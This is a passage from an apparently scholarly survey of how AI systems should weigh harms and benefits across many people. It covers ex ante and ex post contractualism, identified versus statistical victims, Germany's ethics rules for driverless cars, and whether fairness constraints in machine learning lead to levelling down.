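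Horton tries to show that reversals are absurd with a case in which we save people by pressing buttons. If our arms are too short to press two buttons at once, we have to make two decisions and save the limbs and the fingers. If our arms are slightly longer, we can make one decision and save the others. Hart replies that the verdict depends on whether the choices constrain each other, not on arm length. They would constrain each other if, for example, a wiring fault allowed us to save only one merged ward or the other.

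This answers the point about arms but leaves a practical problem for a developer. Suppose one update to a health assistant saves five limbs at the cost of a death, and another saves 1,000 fingers at the cost of 100 cases of paraplegia. On Hart's view, a manager should approve both updates if they arrive separately but reject them if they arrive together. The same people gain and lose either way, so the total of their gains and losses is also the same.

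Voorhoeve similarly argues that what you may do can depend on which options are available. Suppose you may decline to host an asylum seeker in your spare room. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead. The option of hosting the friend therefore matters morally even if you never take it. The example helps less with the two updates, because a developer can package them however it likes.

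Horton later extended the criticism to cases with risk and several decisions. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu, 2021) shows that the same arguments can be made without involving risk, and that they rely on principles about how choices at different times should fit together. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with common views about when people may favour their own interests.

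### A formula for harm to many people

Beckers and colleagues try to build some of these concerns into a formula that an AI system could use. They give each person a *default*, a level of wellbeing below which harm is possible. To measure the harm an action does to someone, they take the lower of the default and the person's wellbeing under the alternative, then subtract the person's actual wellbeing. A negative result counts as zero.

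Adding up these harms can give a different answer from adding up wellbeing. Beckers and colleagues give the example of Billy, a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ. If the hospital kidnaps Billy and transplants his organs, the five patients live and he dies. Maximising expected utility seems to favour the transplants. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that everyone stays in their current state of health, and conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him, whereas leaving him alone harms nobody.

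That conclusion depends on what "current state of health" means for the patients. If their default is the course their illness is already taking, leaving Billy alone harms none of them. If their default is staying alive, their deaths leave them worse off than the default and the transplants would have prevented this, so the formula counts five harms against one. The formula protects Billy only if whoever sets the defaults has already decided that the patients have no claim to be saved by the transplants.

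Beckers and colleagues also let a system weight probabilities, replacing a probability p with w(p). They imagine a maker of driverless cars choosing whether its cars will drive at the speed limit, with one fatal crash in every million trips, or at 80% of that speed, with one in two million. Most people prefer the faster car even when they know the figures. The formula can match this preference if w treats a chance of one in two million as zero. But over 100 million trips the faster cars would kill about 50 more people, and the formula would give those deaths no weight. Weights that describe how people feel about one trip are therefore a poor guide for a company responsible for all of them.

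Finally, they add a penalty α if the average harm to a protected group exceeds the average harm to everyone by more than a threshold β. The developer has to list the protected groups in advance, and a group can be as small as one person. If α is large enough, the system never harms a listed group disproportionately when it has an alternative that doesn't. If every option disproportionately harms a listed group, the penalties cancel out and the system goes back to comparing sums.

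### Two test cases

Suppose the exercise assistant must give all 1,000 people the same advice. Recommending exercise produces a net gain of 800 units, so Harsanyi would recommend it. Under Scanlon's method, which compares complaints one at a time, the assistant would withhold the advice because each heart patient would lose 10 units with it, while nobody else would lose more than 2 without it. Taurek could not cite the number of winners, 900, as a reason to give the advice. For Nozick, much would depend on whether users had freely accepted an honest warning.

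For a defender of limited aggregation, it depends on what the units stand for. If 2 units are years of better sleep and 10 are a few months of chest pain, a healthy person might be allowed to keep the benefit at that cost to a stranger. The smaller claims are then relevant, and the advice wins unless the heart patients' claims get more than 1.8 times the weight for being worse off. If 10 units are a disabling heart attack and 2 are slightly better moods, the advice loses however many people it cheers up. (These are mostly views about whom to help, so someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it would be stricter.)

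Under the formula from Beckers and colleagues, the result depends on the default. If the default is zero, giving the advice does 1,000 units of harm and withholding it does none. If everyone's default is +2, withholding the advice does 1,800 units of harm to the healthy people, so giving it is better by 800. The heart patients' average harm is 9 units above the overall average. If they are on the protected list and β is, say, 5, any penalty above 800 makes withholding the advice better again.

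Suppose a navigation app finds a route that saves a million drivers one minute each but leads to the death of a pedestrian who would have lived another 40 years. If a minute saved is worth a minute of life, the drivers gain less than two years in total, so even a utilitarian should reject the route. The drivers' total gain would exceed the pedestrian's loss only if there were more than about 21 million of them. Critics of utilitarianism often assume that adding up gains and losses must favour the million drivers.

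| Method | Exercise advice | One death, 1 million minutes | One death, 100 million minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Give it | Reject | Accept |
| Comparing complaints one at a time | Withhold it | Reject | Reject |
| Limited aggregation | Depends on whether 2 is relevant to 10 | Reject | Reject |
| Summed harm, default is no change | Withhold it | Reject | Reject |
| Summed harm, default includes the benefit | Give it, unless α is over 800 | Reject | Accept, unless α is over 79 million |

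The methods disagree about the pedestrian only at a scale that few decision-makers reached before software. At that scale, anyone who would reject the route also has to answer Norcross's argument. If each of the 100 million users is equally likely to be the one who dies, the risk shortens each user's expected life by about 13 seconds and the route saves them a minute, so all of them, including the one who dies, would have reason to accept it.

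## Does it matter whether the person harmed can be identified in advance?

An *identified person* is someone the decision-maker knows beforehand will be harmed, while a *statistical person* is whoever turns out to be harmed without the decision-maker knowing in advance who it would be. All 100 million users of the navigation app have reason to accept its faster route as long as each is equally likely to be the one who dies. If everyone knew which pedestrian would die, that pedestrian would have an overwhelming reason to object.

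The economist Thomas Schelling introduced this distinction in 1968. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) recounts his prediction that people would flood the post office with coins to pay for a six-year-old girl's operation, but would hardly react to news that slightly more patients were about to die because hospitals were underfunded. In later experiments, people gave more when researchers had already chosen the recipient than when the researchers were about to choose one, even though donors would never learn anything about the recipient in either case. Philosophers disagree about whether people are right to treat these cases differently.

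### Three vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick devised the standard test cases in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In these cases, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one type of vaccine.

- **Vaccine 1** saves every child but leaves each of them with a paralysed leg.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine doesn't work. One child's luck doesn't affect another's.
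- **Vaccine 3** fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for the other 1,000 because of their genes. We know who they are.

Contractualists compare individual complaints, so they have to decide how strong a complaint against a risk is. *Ex post* contractualists look at how people end up. Vaccine 2 will almost certainly leave about 1,000 children dead, each of whom will have a complaint against dying. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a 0.1% risk of death gives a child a complaint a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death.

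Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, scores full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0.

| | Average wellbeing | Worst prospects of any child | Worst outcome for any child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 0 |
| Vaccine 3 | 9.99 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who adds up wellbeing prefers both Vaccine 2 and Vaccine 3 to Vaccine 1. Ex post contractualists prefer Vaccine 1 to both. Ex ante contractualists rank Vaccine 2 first because it gives every child the best prospects. They prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3 because each of the 1,000 known children loses 8 units with Vaccine 3, whereas no other child loses more than 2 with Vaccine 1.

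Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 starts with a single child, Clara. Anyone choosing only for her sake would give her Vaccine 2, since 9.99 is more than 8. If she then died, she would have no complaint about the choice. Choosing for a million children is like making Clara's choice a million times, and we can tell each child that we chose what was best for them given what we knew. An ex post contractualist must say that a child who dies has a strong complaint if others took the same gamble, but none if the child took it alone. Frick thinks this wrongly lets other people's fates strengthen one person's complaint.

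The ex post view also seems to forbid much of ordinary life. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses people who never fly but live under flight paths. If ten million of them each have a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris, we can expect about ten injuries. Each injury is worse than anything a single traveller would lose if we banned flying.

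Endörfer nevertheless defends the ex post view, because compensation is hard to explain on the ex ante view. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm to debris from a plane. If he can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk, the airline seems to owe him only for that risk, which is one dollar if an arm is worth a million. Endörfer finds this callous. Ex post contractualists can say that Jeb has a claim for the whole arm. They can also allow some risky activities on condition that those who run them pay such claims, though no payment can help a child who has died.

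### Procedures carried out in stages

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because of a different kind of case. Suppose a rule picks a few people at random and subjects them to painful, dangerous medical experiments against their will. If the experiments produce enough new treatments, the rule could improve everyone's prospects, so nobody could object to it in advance.

Suikkanen explains Frick's reply, the *decomposition test*, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019). When a procedure involves several voluntary actions, each action must be justifiable to every person at the time someone performs it. The draw might pass. But when the researchers operate on the person they have drawn, they know who will suffer and cannot justify the operation to that person, so the procedure fails. Vaccine 2 passes because, once doctors have given it, nobody has to do anything further to the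 unlucky children.

The test can also rule out procedures that everyone would have wanted. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die unless the company pays for an expensive rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because someone facing certain death has a stronger claim than anyone whose risk would fall by 2 percentage points.

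Now suppose the company had asked all 101 miners to choose a policy beforehand, when each was equally likely to be the one trapped. A policy of rescue would give each of them a 2.97% risk of death. Spending the money on safety instead would give each a 1.98% risk, including the chance of being left in the shaft. They would all have reason to choose safety. Yet under the decomposition test, the managers could not follow that policy once they knew Jones was trapped.

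### Letting the numbers back in

Rüger argues that the ex ante view brings back the aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 thick ones, which will stop the bullets but shatter and permanently scar the people inside. The scars lower a hostage's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her, because she would lose 10 units and each of the others would lose only half a unit.

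Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which box. Each hostage can expect 9.62 units if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualists must therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

Under the same calculation, that person would be spared with 20 hostages but not with 22, although each possible injury is just as bad in both cases. When everyone has the same prospects, each person's expected wellbeing equals the average, so ex ante contractualists will agree with people who add up benefits and harms across individuals. Frick accepts this and calls it counting the numbers without aggregating. He has a point, since adding hostages does lower each one's chance of being in the ordinary box. But contractualism was supposed to protect a person from being sacrificed for many small gains, and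 here Zeta has that protection only if she can be identified in advance.

Rüger also imagines two vaccines that each fail for a different group of 1,000 children, whom nobody can identify. We choose one at random. Then a technician recovers a lost database that shows which children our vaccine will fail. An ex ante contractualist now has to count 1,000 complaints about certain death against our vaccine, but only complaints about a tiny risk of death against the other, and so should switch. Switching would lead to just as many deaths, but among children we can't identify. By the same reasoning, a company choosing between two AI models that would harm equally many people would have to avoid the one its auditors had studied closely enough to identify the victims.

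### Ted and the New Yorkers

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) gives an example in which favouring identified people leads to many more deaths. A lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save those 800, or we can save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, so on the ex ante view Ted has by far the strongest claim. Francis thinks it is obviously wrong to save him instead of 800 others.

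Frick concedes something similar about the mine. If the safety money would protect 1,000 miners instead of 100, it would save about 20 lives, and he thinks that at some number like this we should leave Jones. His solution is that complaints are only one part of morality and effects on people's wellbeing also count. Francis replies that this second part would need to favour the 800 New Yorkers without also letting headaches outweigh a death. Anyone who worked out how to do that would have a full theory of such cases and would not need ex ante complaints.

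Francis doesn't accept the ex post view either. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, so ex post contractualists treat the case as if one person held all 99 million tickets, and stop the lottery. But if Bill were the only ticket holder and had one ticket, we could surely prevent the broken fingers instead, because his risk would be about a tenth of the risk of a fatal injury on an average American car journey. Bill faces the same risk when he is one of the 99 million ticket holders. If his claim can outweigh the broken fingers only when millions of others also hold tickets, we are no longer considering him as a separate person.

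On Francis's own view, even a small risk of death is relevant when it competes with a certain death, so the New Yorkers' many small claims can together outweigh Ted's. But by the argument about Bill, the broken fingers also count in the large lottery, and there are enough of them to outweigh the competing claims. The view therefore has the troubling implication that we should let the lottery go ahead even though it will almost certainly kill someone.

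### Is there another reason to favour identified people?

The philosopher Norman Daniels suggests that fairness favours an identified person, because it is worse for one person to bear all of a risk than for several people to share it. Żuradzki replies that fairness sometimes favours people we can't identify. Suppose five men will die unless we act, and we can either save Anthony or save one of the other four without knowing which. If spreading chances fairly matters, we should choose the second option, since it gives four people a 25% chance each.

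Żuradzki concludes that identifiability has no moral weight of its own, and questions what would count as identifying someone. Knowing a person's surname, ID number or genotype gives us no reason to think them more deserving of help. What counts as identification is a pressing question for software, which may give user 48,213 a high risk score that no human ever reads.

In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) offers a different defence. In one example, you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The risk of killing is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box. If the box is empty and you fire the revolver, nobody's interests could justify your choice to the person you shot at. This is a reason to favour people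 we know exist over people who may not. The argument does less to help Ted, since the New Yorkers certainly exist.

### A complaint about both the risk and the harm

Suikkanen tries to combine the ex ante and ex post views. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and about both the risk and the death if it does. Suikkanen therefore judges policies by how people end up, but counts each person's complaint about the risk they faced as well as any complaint about the harm they suffered.

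With Vaccine 1, every child faced a very high risk of a paralysed leg and ended up with one. With Vaccine 2, the unlucky children died, but they had faced only a small risk of death. If complaints about risk are strong enough, the children with paralysed legs have more to complain about, and we should choose Vaccine 2. The 1,000 known children in the Vaccine 3 case faced certain death, so their complaints are stronger still. Suikkanen can therefore reach the same verdicts as Frick while holding that children who die have a full complaint about their deaths.

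On Rüger's scale, a paralysed leg is a loss of 2 units and death a loss of 10. If we measure a risk by its expected loss, Vaccine 1 imposes a risk of 2 units and Vaccine 2 a risk of 0.01. Complaints about risk would therefore make Vaccine 2 the better choice only if each unit of risk counted about four times as much as a unit of actual harm. With a six-chamber revolver, Smith's complaint about the risk would then be about two thirds as strong as a complaint about death, although Suikkanen allows that it may be much weaker. And if paralysis is certain, adding a complaint about the risk of paralysis seems to count the same harm twice.

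### Deciding as you would with full information

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that a choice can be wrong even if it gives everyone better prospects. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind. Teresa, a stranger, can give both of them one of two medicines. Perfect sight scores 1, a considerable impairment 0.8 and a severe impairment 0.65.

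| | First possibility (50%) | Second possibility (50%) | Each child's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives both children better prospects. But suppose Teresa cares especially about whoever is worse off, so she would choose the equal medicine if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, and also if she knew that Adam would be. Because she knows she would choose it either way, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. In general, if you know that you would rightly prefer one option in every possible situation, you should already prefer it.

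The principle requires the same verdict on Vaccine 2 and Vaccine 3, and that verdict depends on what a person would choose if they knew who the victims would be. An ex post contractualist who would reject Vaccine 3 must also reject Vaccine 2, because the children who die have equally strong complaints, whoever they are. Someone who adds up wellbeing would accept both. Frick rejects Vaccine 3 but accepts Vaccine 2, which is inconsistent with the principle.

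He could reply that having had a fair chance is part of what happened to a child. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this. If it is less unfair for Bill to be severely impaired when he had an equal chance of perfect sight, Teresa can take that into account in both possibilities, and may then prefer the risky medicine. The principle also doesn't settle the choice when only one person's interests are at stake. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would want the risky medicine if she knew it would work well for him and the equal one if she knew it wouldn't, so no option is best in every situation.

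Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's real-world example is breast cancer screening. In 2009, a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that an agent acting for one woman should choose what gives her the best prospects. But they argue that public officials also have a duty to those who end up worst off, and might do better to spend money on making screening less burdensome, even if this slightly lowered every woman's prospects. An AI health assistant raises the same issue, because it advises one user at a time while its developer sets a policy for all of them.

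### Prospects depend on the description

Mahtani shows in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that whether a person's prospects are good or bad can depend on how we describe that person. For example, a doctor called Penelope is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, but has only one dose of a medicine. A full dose is worth 10 units of wellbeing, half a dose is worth 4, and no dose is worth 0. Penelope hears that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones is running late, but she doesn't know which of them is Alice.

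If Penelope gives the whole dose to whoever came first, Alice and Belinda each have expected wellbeing of 5. If she splits it, each gets 4. Giving it to the first arrival seems better for both patients. But the same two women are Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and under that policy Ms Smith gets 10 and Ms Jones gets nothing, so it is clearly worse for Ms Jones than splitting the dose.

One solution is to call a policy better for everyone only if it is better for each person under every suitable way of describing the people affected. Suppose we list the vaccinated children as "the child who fares worst", "the child who fares second worst" and so on. With Vaccine 2, the child who fares worst will almost certainly die, so that child has better prospects with Vaccine 1. Vaccine 2 is then no longer better for everyone, and Frick's main argument for it fails. The alternative is to accept a policy if it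 is better for everyone under at least one set of descriptions, but Mahtani argues that this turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism.

### What a predictive model changes

Suppose a health assistant recommends a supplement to 1,000 users. The supplement gives 999 of them 1 unit of wellbeing each, but the other has a rare reaction and loses 100 units. The developer then uses a model to identify who will have the reaction.

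| | Before running the model | After running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to user 613 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| Risk to each other user | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| Expected effect on user 613 | +0.9 | −100 |
| Expected effect on each other user | +0.9 | +1 |
| Users harmed if everyone takes it | 1 | 1 |
| Average effect if everyone takes it | +0.9 | +0.9 |

The last two rows stay the same because running the model changes neither the supplement nor anyone's body. Yet an ex ante contractualist would allow the recommendation before running the model and forbid it afterwards, because one user now has a complaint of 100 units and nobody else stands to gain more than 1.

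If the assistant can give different people different advice, it can warn user 613 and recommend the supplement to everyone else, which raises the total from 899 to 999 and harms nobody. The conflict remains only when everyone must get the same thing, as with Frick's single vaccine or an ingredient added to a city's water.

Real models' predictions are less certain, but even imperfect ones can change the ex ante verdict. Suppose a million people use the assistant, 1,000 of them would have the reaction, and a model flags 99% of those 1,000 but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A flagged user then has only about a 9% risk, because most flags are false alarms. Even so, a flagged user who took the supplement would lose about 8 units on average, far more than anyone else could gain. For a flagged user's risk to reach 99%, the model would have to wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 of the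 users who wouldn't have the reaction.

### May a designer decline to run it?

A designer might be tempted not to find out who will be harmed. Suppose we can produce only Vaccine 1 or a version of Vaccine 3 that will fail 1,000 children we haven't identified. An ex ante contractualist would choose Vaccine 3, which gives each child prospects of 9.99. If a genetic test identified the 1,000 children, the contractualist would have to switch to Vaccine 1, which gives each child 8. So every child seems to have reason to hope that nobody runs the test.

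If we could produce both vaccines, every child would have reason to want the test. We could give Vaccine 1 to the 1,000 children with the gene and Vaccine 3 to the others. Nobody would die, and the average would rise to 9.998. A company that refuses to run a model on the grounds that it must treat everyone alike should therefore first check whether it could treat people differently.

Frick would allow the vaccine if identifying the children were extremely expensive, because there are limits to what we can be expected to spend on finding out about each child. But if the test were simple and free, he thinks we would have to act as if we knew the results. Żuradzki objects that our duties to the children would then depend on the price of a test, so a cheaper test could change which vaccine was right without changing anything about the children. The expense of finding out will seldom excuse a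 software company, because a company that already has the data can often run a model for very little, though collecting new health data may reduce users' privacy.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are stricter. If Teresa could easily find out which child would do badly, she could not defend her choice to Bill by saying that she hadn't known. Refusing to find out wouldn't help her anyway, because on their principle she should reject the policy now if she would reject it whichever child turned out to do badly.

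In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) makes the strength of a person's complaint depend on whether the victim is already determined, regardless of what anyone knows. In one of his cases, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and the government can contain it in two ways. One will cause a man in Florida to lose his leg. The other will release dust over 40 million Californians and kill the one person with a certain genetic trait. Steuwer gives that person a full complaint against death, even if nobody knows who it is, so the government should let the man lose his leg. But if a truly random roulette wheel would pick the victim instead, each Californian can complain only about a one-in-40-million chance of death, and the government may choose the California option.

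On this view, running a model can't create a complaint, because it only reveals who already had one. If User 613's reaction came from a gene, it was always going to happen. But it is hard to tell fixed harms from random ones. Rüger doubts that this kind of physical chance exists. If it doesn't, every victim is determined in advance, and Steuwer's view would treat the roulette wheel case the same way as the dust case.

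The most defensible course is to choose a policy that the designer could still defend if the victims' names were known, and then to run the model whenever the results could help protect someone. A designer who would abandon the policy after learning the names has no good reason to be more comfortable with it before then.

### Germany's rules for driverless cars

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) addressed this question for cars. For accidents that a car cannot avoid, its Rule 9 bans any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. The commission added that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

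The rule refers to "victims" but does not say that anyone must have identified them. The idea that identification matters comes from an interview, TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, which compares the rule with shooting down a hijacked plane. The people on the plane are real, identifiable individuals, whereas programmers reduce casualties without knowing who the victims will be. The interview adds that the number of people harmed is not the only consideration, and that a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several.

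Suppose new software would cut road deaths from 100 a year to 60, but five of those 60 would have survived with human drivers. Nobody knows in advance who the five will be. The commission would probably allow the software, since it makes licensing depend on whether automated driving causes less harm than human driving. The commission might not allow it if the software saved passengers by steering towards bystanders, because rule 9 also says that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

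The hard case is an instruction to swerve towards the smaller group. It looks like general programming because the victims are unknown when a programmer writes it, but by the time the car follows it, the sensors have detected particular people and the car is offsetting one against another. Under Rule 8, programmers cannot standardise genuine choices between lives in a way that is beyond ethical question. Germany passed its Autonomous Driving Act in 2021, partly as a result of the commission's work, but Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the act's treatment of such dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

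Frick's decomposition test doesn't settle the case either, unless it applies to the actions of machines. A human driver who swerved would be taking a separate action against someone they could see. With a driverless car, the last human action may be installing the software, months before anyone steps into the road. But if automating the final step were enough to pass the test, Scanlon's forced medical experiments would become acceptable if a robot carried them out. The test therefore has to cover what the system does after it detects someone, as well as what its designers knew when they built it.

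The commission was clearer about whether a company may avoid finding out who is harmed. Rule 11 requires manufacturers and operators to keep monitoring their systems after delivery and to make any feasible and reasonable improvements. If crash data showed that the five extra deaths were mostly wheelchair users whom the cameras had missed, the manufacturer could not defend itself by saying it had never checked.

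## Do fairness constraints protect the people who lose?

A carmaker whose cameras kept missing wheelchair users could require its software to detect them as reliably as it detects everyone else. Machine learning researchers call such a requirement a *fairness constraint*. It usually requires some statistic to be the same for each of a few named groups, such as men and women. Recommendations often harm one group more than another, and a fairness constraint protects the group that loses only if the statistic reflects how well people fare, which the most common ones often don't.

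### Three definitions

Suppose a system recommends blood tests for diabetes. Let π(X) = 1 mean that it recommends a test, let D = 1 mean that the person has diabetes, and let G be the person's group.

- *Equal recommendation rates*, or demographic parity: P(π(X) = 1 | G = a) = P(π(X) = 1 | G = b). The system recommends the test to the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates*: P(π(X) = 1 | D = 0, G = a) = P(π(X) = 1 | D = 0, G = b). The same share of healthy people in each group gets an unnecessary test. Replacing D = 0 with D = 1 instead equalises *recall*, the share of ill people the system catches.
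- *Calibration within groups*: P(D = 1 | score = s, G = g) = s for every group and score. If the system gives some people a 10% risk, then 10% of them have diabetes, whichever group they belong to.

None of these formulas contains Y(1) or Y(0), a person's outcomes with and without the recommendation, so a system can satisfy them while making people worse off.

Suppose the exercise assistant has 500 younger users and 500 older ones, and has records of all their heart conditions. Ten of the younger users and 90 of the older ones have a heart condition. The best policy is to recommend exercise to everyone without a heart condition, which is 98% of the younger group and 82% of the older one. A developer who must equalise these rates can withhold the advice from 80 healthy younger people or give it to 80 older people with heart conditions.

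| Policy | Younger people advised | Older people advised | Average gain, younger | Average gain, older | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each person | 98% | 82% | 1.96 | 1.64 | 1,800 |
| Equal rates, by withholding advice | 82% | 82% | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1,640 |
| Equal rates, by advising heart patients | 98% | 98% | 1.96 | 0.04 | 1,000 |

Neither change helps anyone. Withholding the advice costs less, so software that looks for the best total under the constraint will choose it.

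*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) finds the same conflict in real data. It estimates diabetes risk from the age, body mass index and race of about 15,000 American adults. Testing everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, as earlier research recommends, would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. Raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans would bring both figures to 75%.

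A threshold of 1.5% implies that catching a case early is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. An Asian American with a 2% risk would miss a test whose expected benefit is a third more than its cost, while a White American with a 1.2% risk would take a test whose expected benefit is a fifth less than its cost. Both groups would be worse off on average. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every way risk can be distributed within the groups, the policy that is best for each patient violates both equal recommendation rates and equal false positive rates.

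*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) cites proofs that the best policy for equalising the rates under either constraint sets a separate threshold for each group. An Asian American and a White American with the same 2% risk would then get different advice.

Calibration avoids that problem but allows others. An earlier version of the paper (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood. If people of different races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the bank's scores are calibrated. Yet the bank can use them to refuse loans to reliable minority borrowers who live in high-risk neighbourhoods.

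### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down results naturally from how developers enforce fairness constraints. Their main example is a lung cancer prediction system with lower recall for Black patients than for white patients.

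Suppose the system catches 70 of every 100 future cancers in Black patients and 90 of every 100 in white patients. The developer can first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises the number caught to, say, 80 but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If catching more would require too many scans, the developer can close the remaining gap by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk until the system catches only 80 of every 100 of their cancers. Ten more of every 100 white patients with cancer then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits from this second change.

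The constraint permits this because it requires the two numbers to match but doesn't set how high they should be. Developers then choose the most accurate system that satisfies it. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these, so the most accurate solution usually raises one group's figure and lowers the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, using examples from the toolkits' own guides. With Fairlearn, they enforced three constraints, one at a time, on a standard dataset about American adults. Each constraint raised the figure for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the advantaged group. A method from IBM's toolkit had the same effect on credit data. They also cite research on computer vision in which most methods narrowed the gap in recall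 by lowering average recall for every group.

A fall in one group's rate of positive decisions isn't always levelling down, because it may be the only way to raise the other group's rate. To test whether the fall was necessary, Mittelstadt and colleagues replaced the equality constraint with a minimum rate for every group. On the same American data, this raised women's rate to match men's without lowering men's. The earlier loss to men was therefore avoidable, although the alternative reduced overall accuracy. These results come from the data used to fit the system, so performance on new people could differ.

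A minimum works well for recall in cancer screening, where higher recall means fewer missed cancers. A minimum recommendation rate can harm people. If the exercise assistant had to recommend exercise to at least 98% of each group, it would have to choose the last row of the table, where 80 older heart patients lose 10 units of welfare each.

Some constraints do worse still. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants to a college that could admit a quarter of them and wanted both strong students and more students from a disadvantaged group. They tested five definitions of fairness based on cause and effect, such as requiring that an applicant's race not affect the decision even indirectly. Under every definition, some other policy could have admitted both a stronger class and more students from the disadvantaged group. Two definitions allowed only a lottery with equal chances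 for every applicant.

This stronger result doesn't cover equal recommendation rates or equal false positive rates. When places are scarce, a policy that equalizes one of these rates can be a reasonable compromise, because a place taken from one group can go to the other. The exercise advice isn't scarce, so withholding it from a younger person frees nothing for an older one.

### Reasons to accept the loss

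Defenders of equality constraints can reply that equal treatment matters even when it doesn't affect anyone's welfare. American legal history suggests that it does, but that the reason for the equality also matters. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), Jackson, Mississippi, had closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black residents share them. The Supreme Court allowed the closure, which left everyone equally without public pools but expressed contempt for Black residents.

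Benton County in Oregon also levelled down when it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support, because the county meant it as a temporary step towards letting everyone marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified in such cases. They doubt that it is often justified in software, where developers seldom give a reason for how they reached equality.

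A stronger defence is that the records may be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest Black and white Americans at different rates for the same offences, especially minor ones such as drug use. A system trained to predict arrests can therefore overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit another crime. Its scores may look perfectly calibrated because the arrests used to check them contain the same bias.

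Suppose 80 of the 90 heart conditions recorded among the older users were false diagnoses. Advising 98% of both groups would then be the right policy, and those 80 people would gain 2 units each. But a developer who required equal rates might not get that policy. If the software treated the false diagnoses as true, it would still calculate that withholding advice from 80 younger people does less harm than advising the 80 older people.

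An unequal rate is therefore a good reason to check the records, but equalising the rate is a poor way to correct them. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes that are less open to bias, such as arrests for violent crime. The equivalent for the assistant would be to have doctors re-examine a sample of the older patients.

### Raising the worst-off group

A developer can instead constrain welfare itself. One option is to choose the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest possible average:

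maximise over π the lowest value of E(Y(π(X)) | G = g) among the groups

This rule guarantees that no available policy would give every group a higher average than the worst-off group has now. It never favours levelling down, but it doesn't always prevent it. In the table, the older group is worst off with an average of 1.64, whether or not the developer withholds advice from the 80 younger people. The rule ranks the two policies equally, so the developer needs a tie-breaker, such as maximising the next-worst group's average.

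Developers can apply the same idea to chatbots with a method sometimes called max-min RLHF. They sort raters into groups, train a reward model for each group, and adjust the chatbot to raise whichever group's average reward is lowest. A related method gives more weight during training to the group whose choices the model predicts worst.

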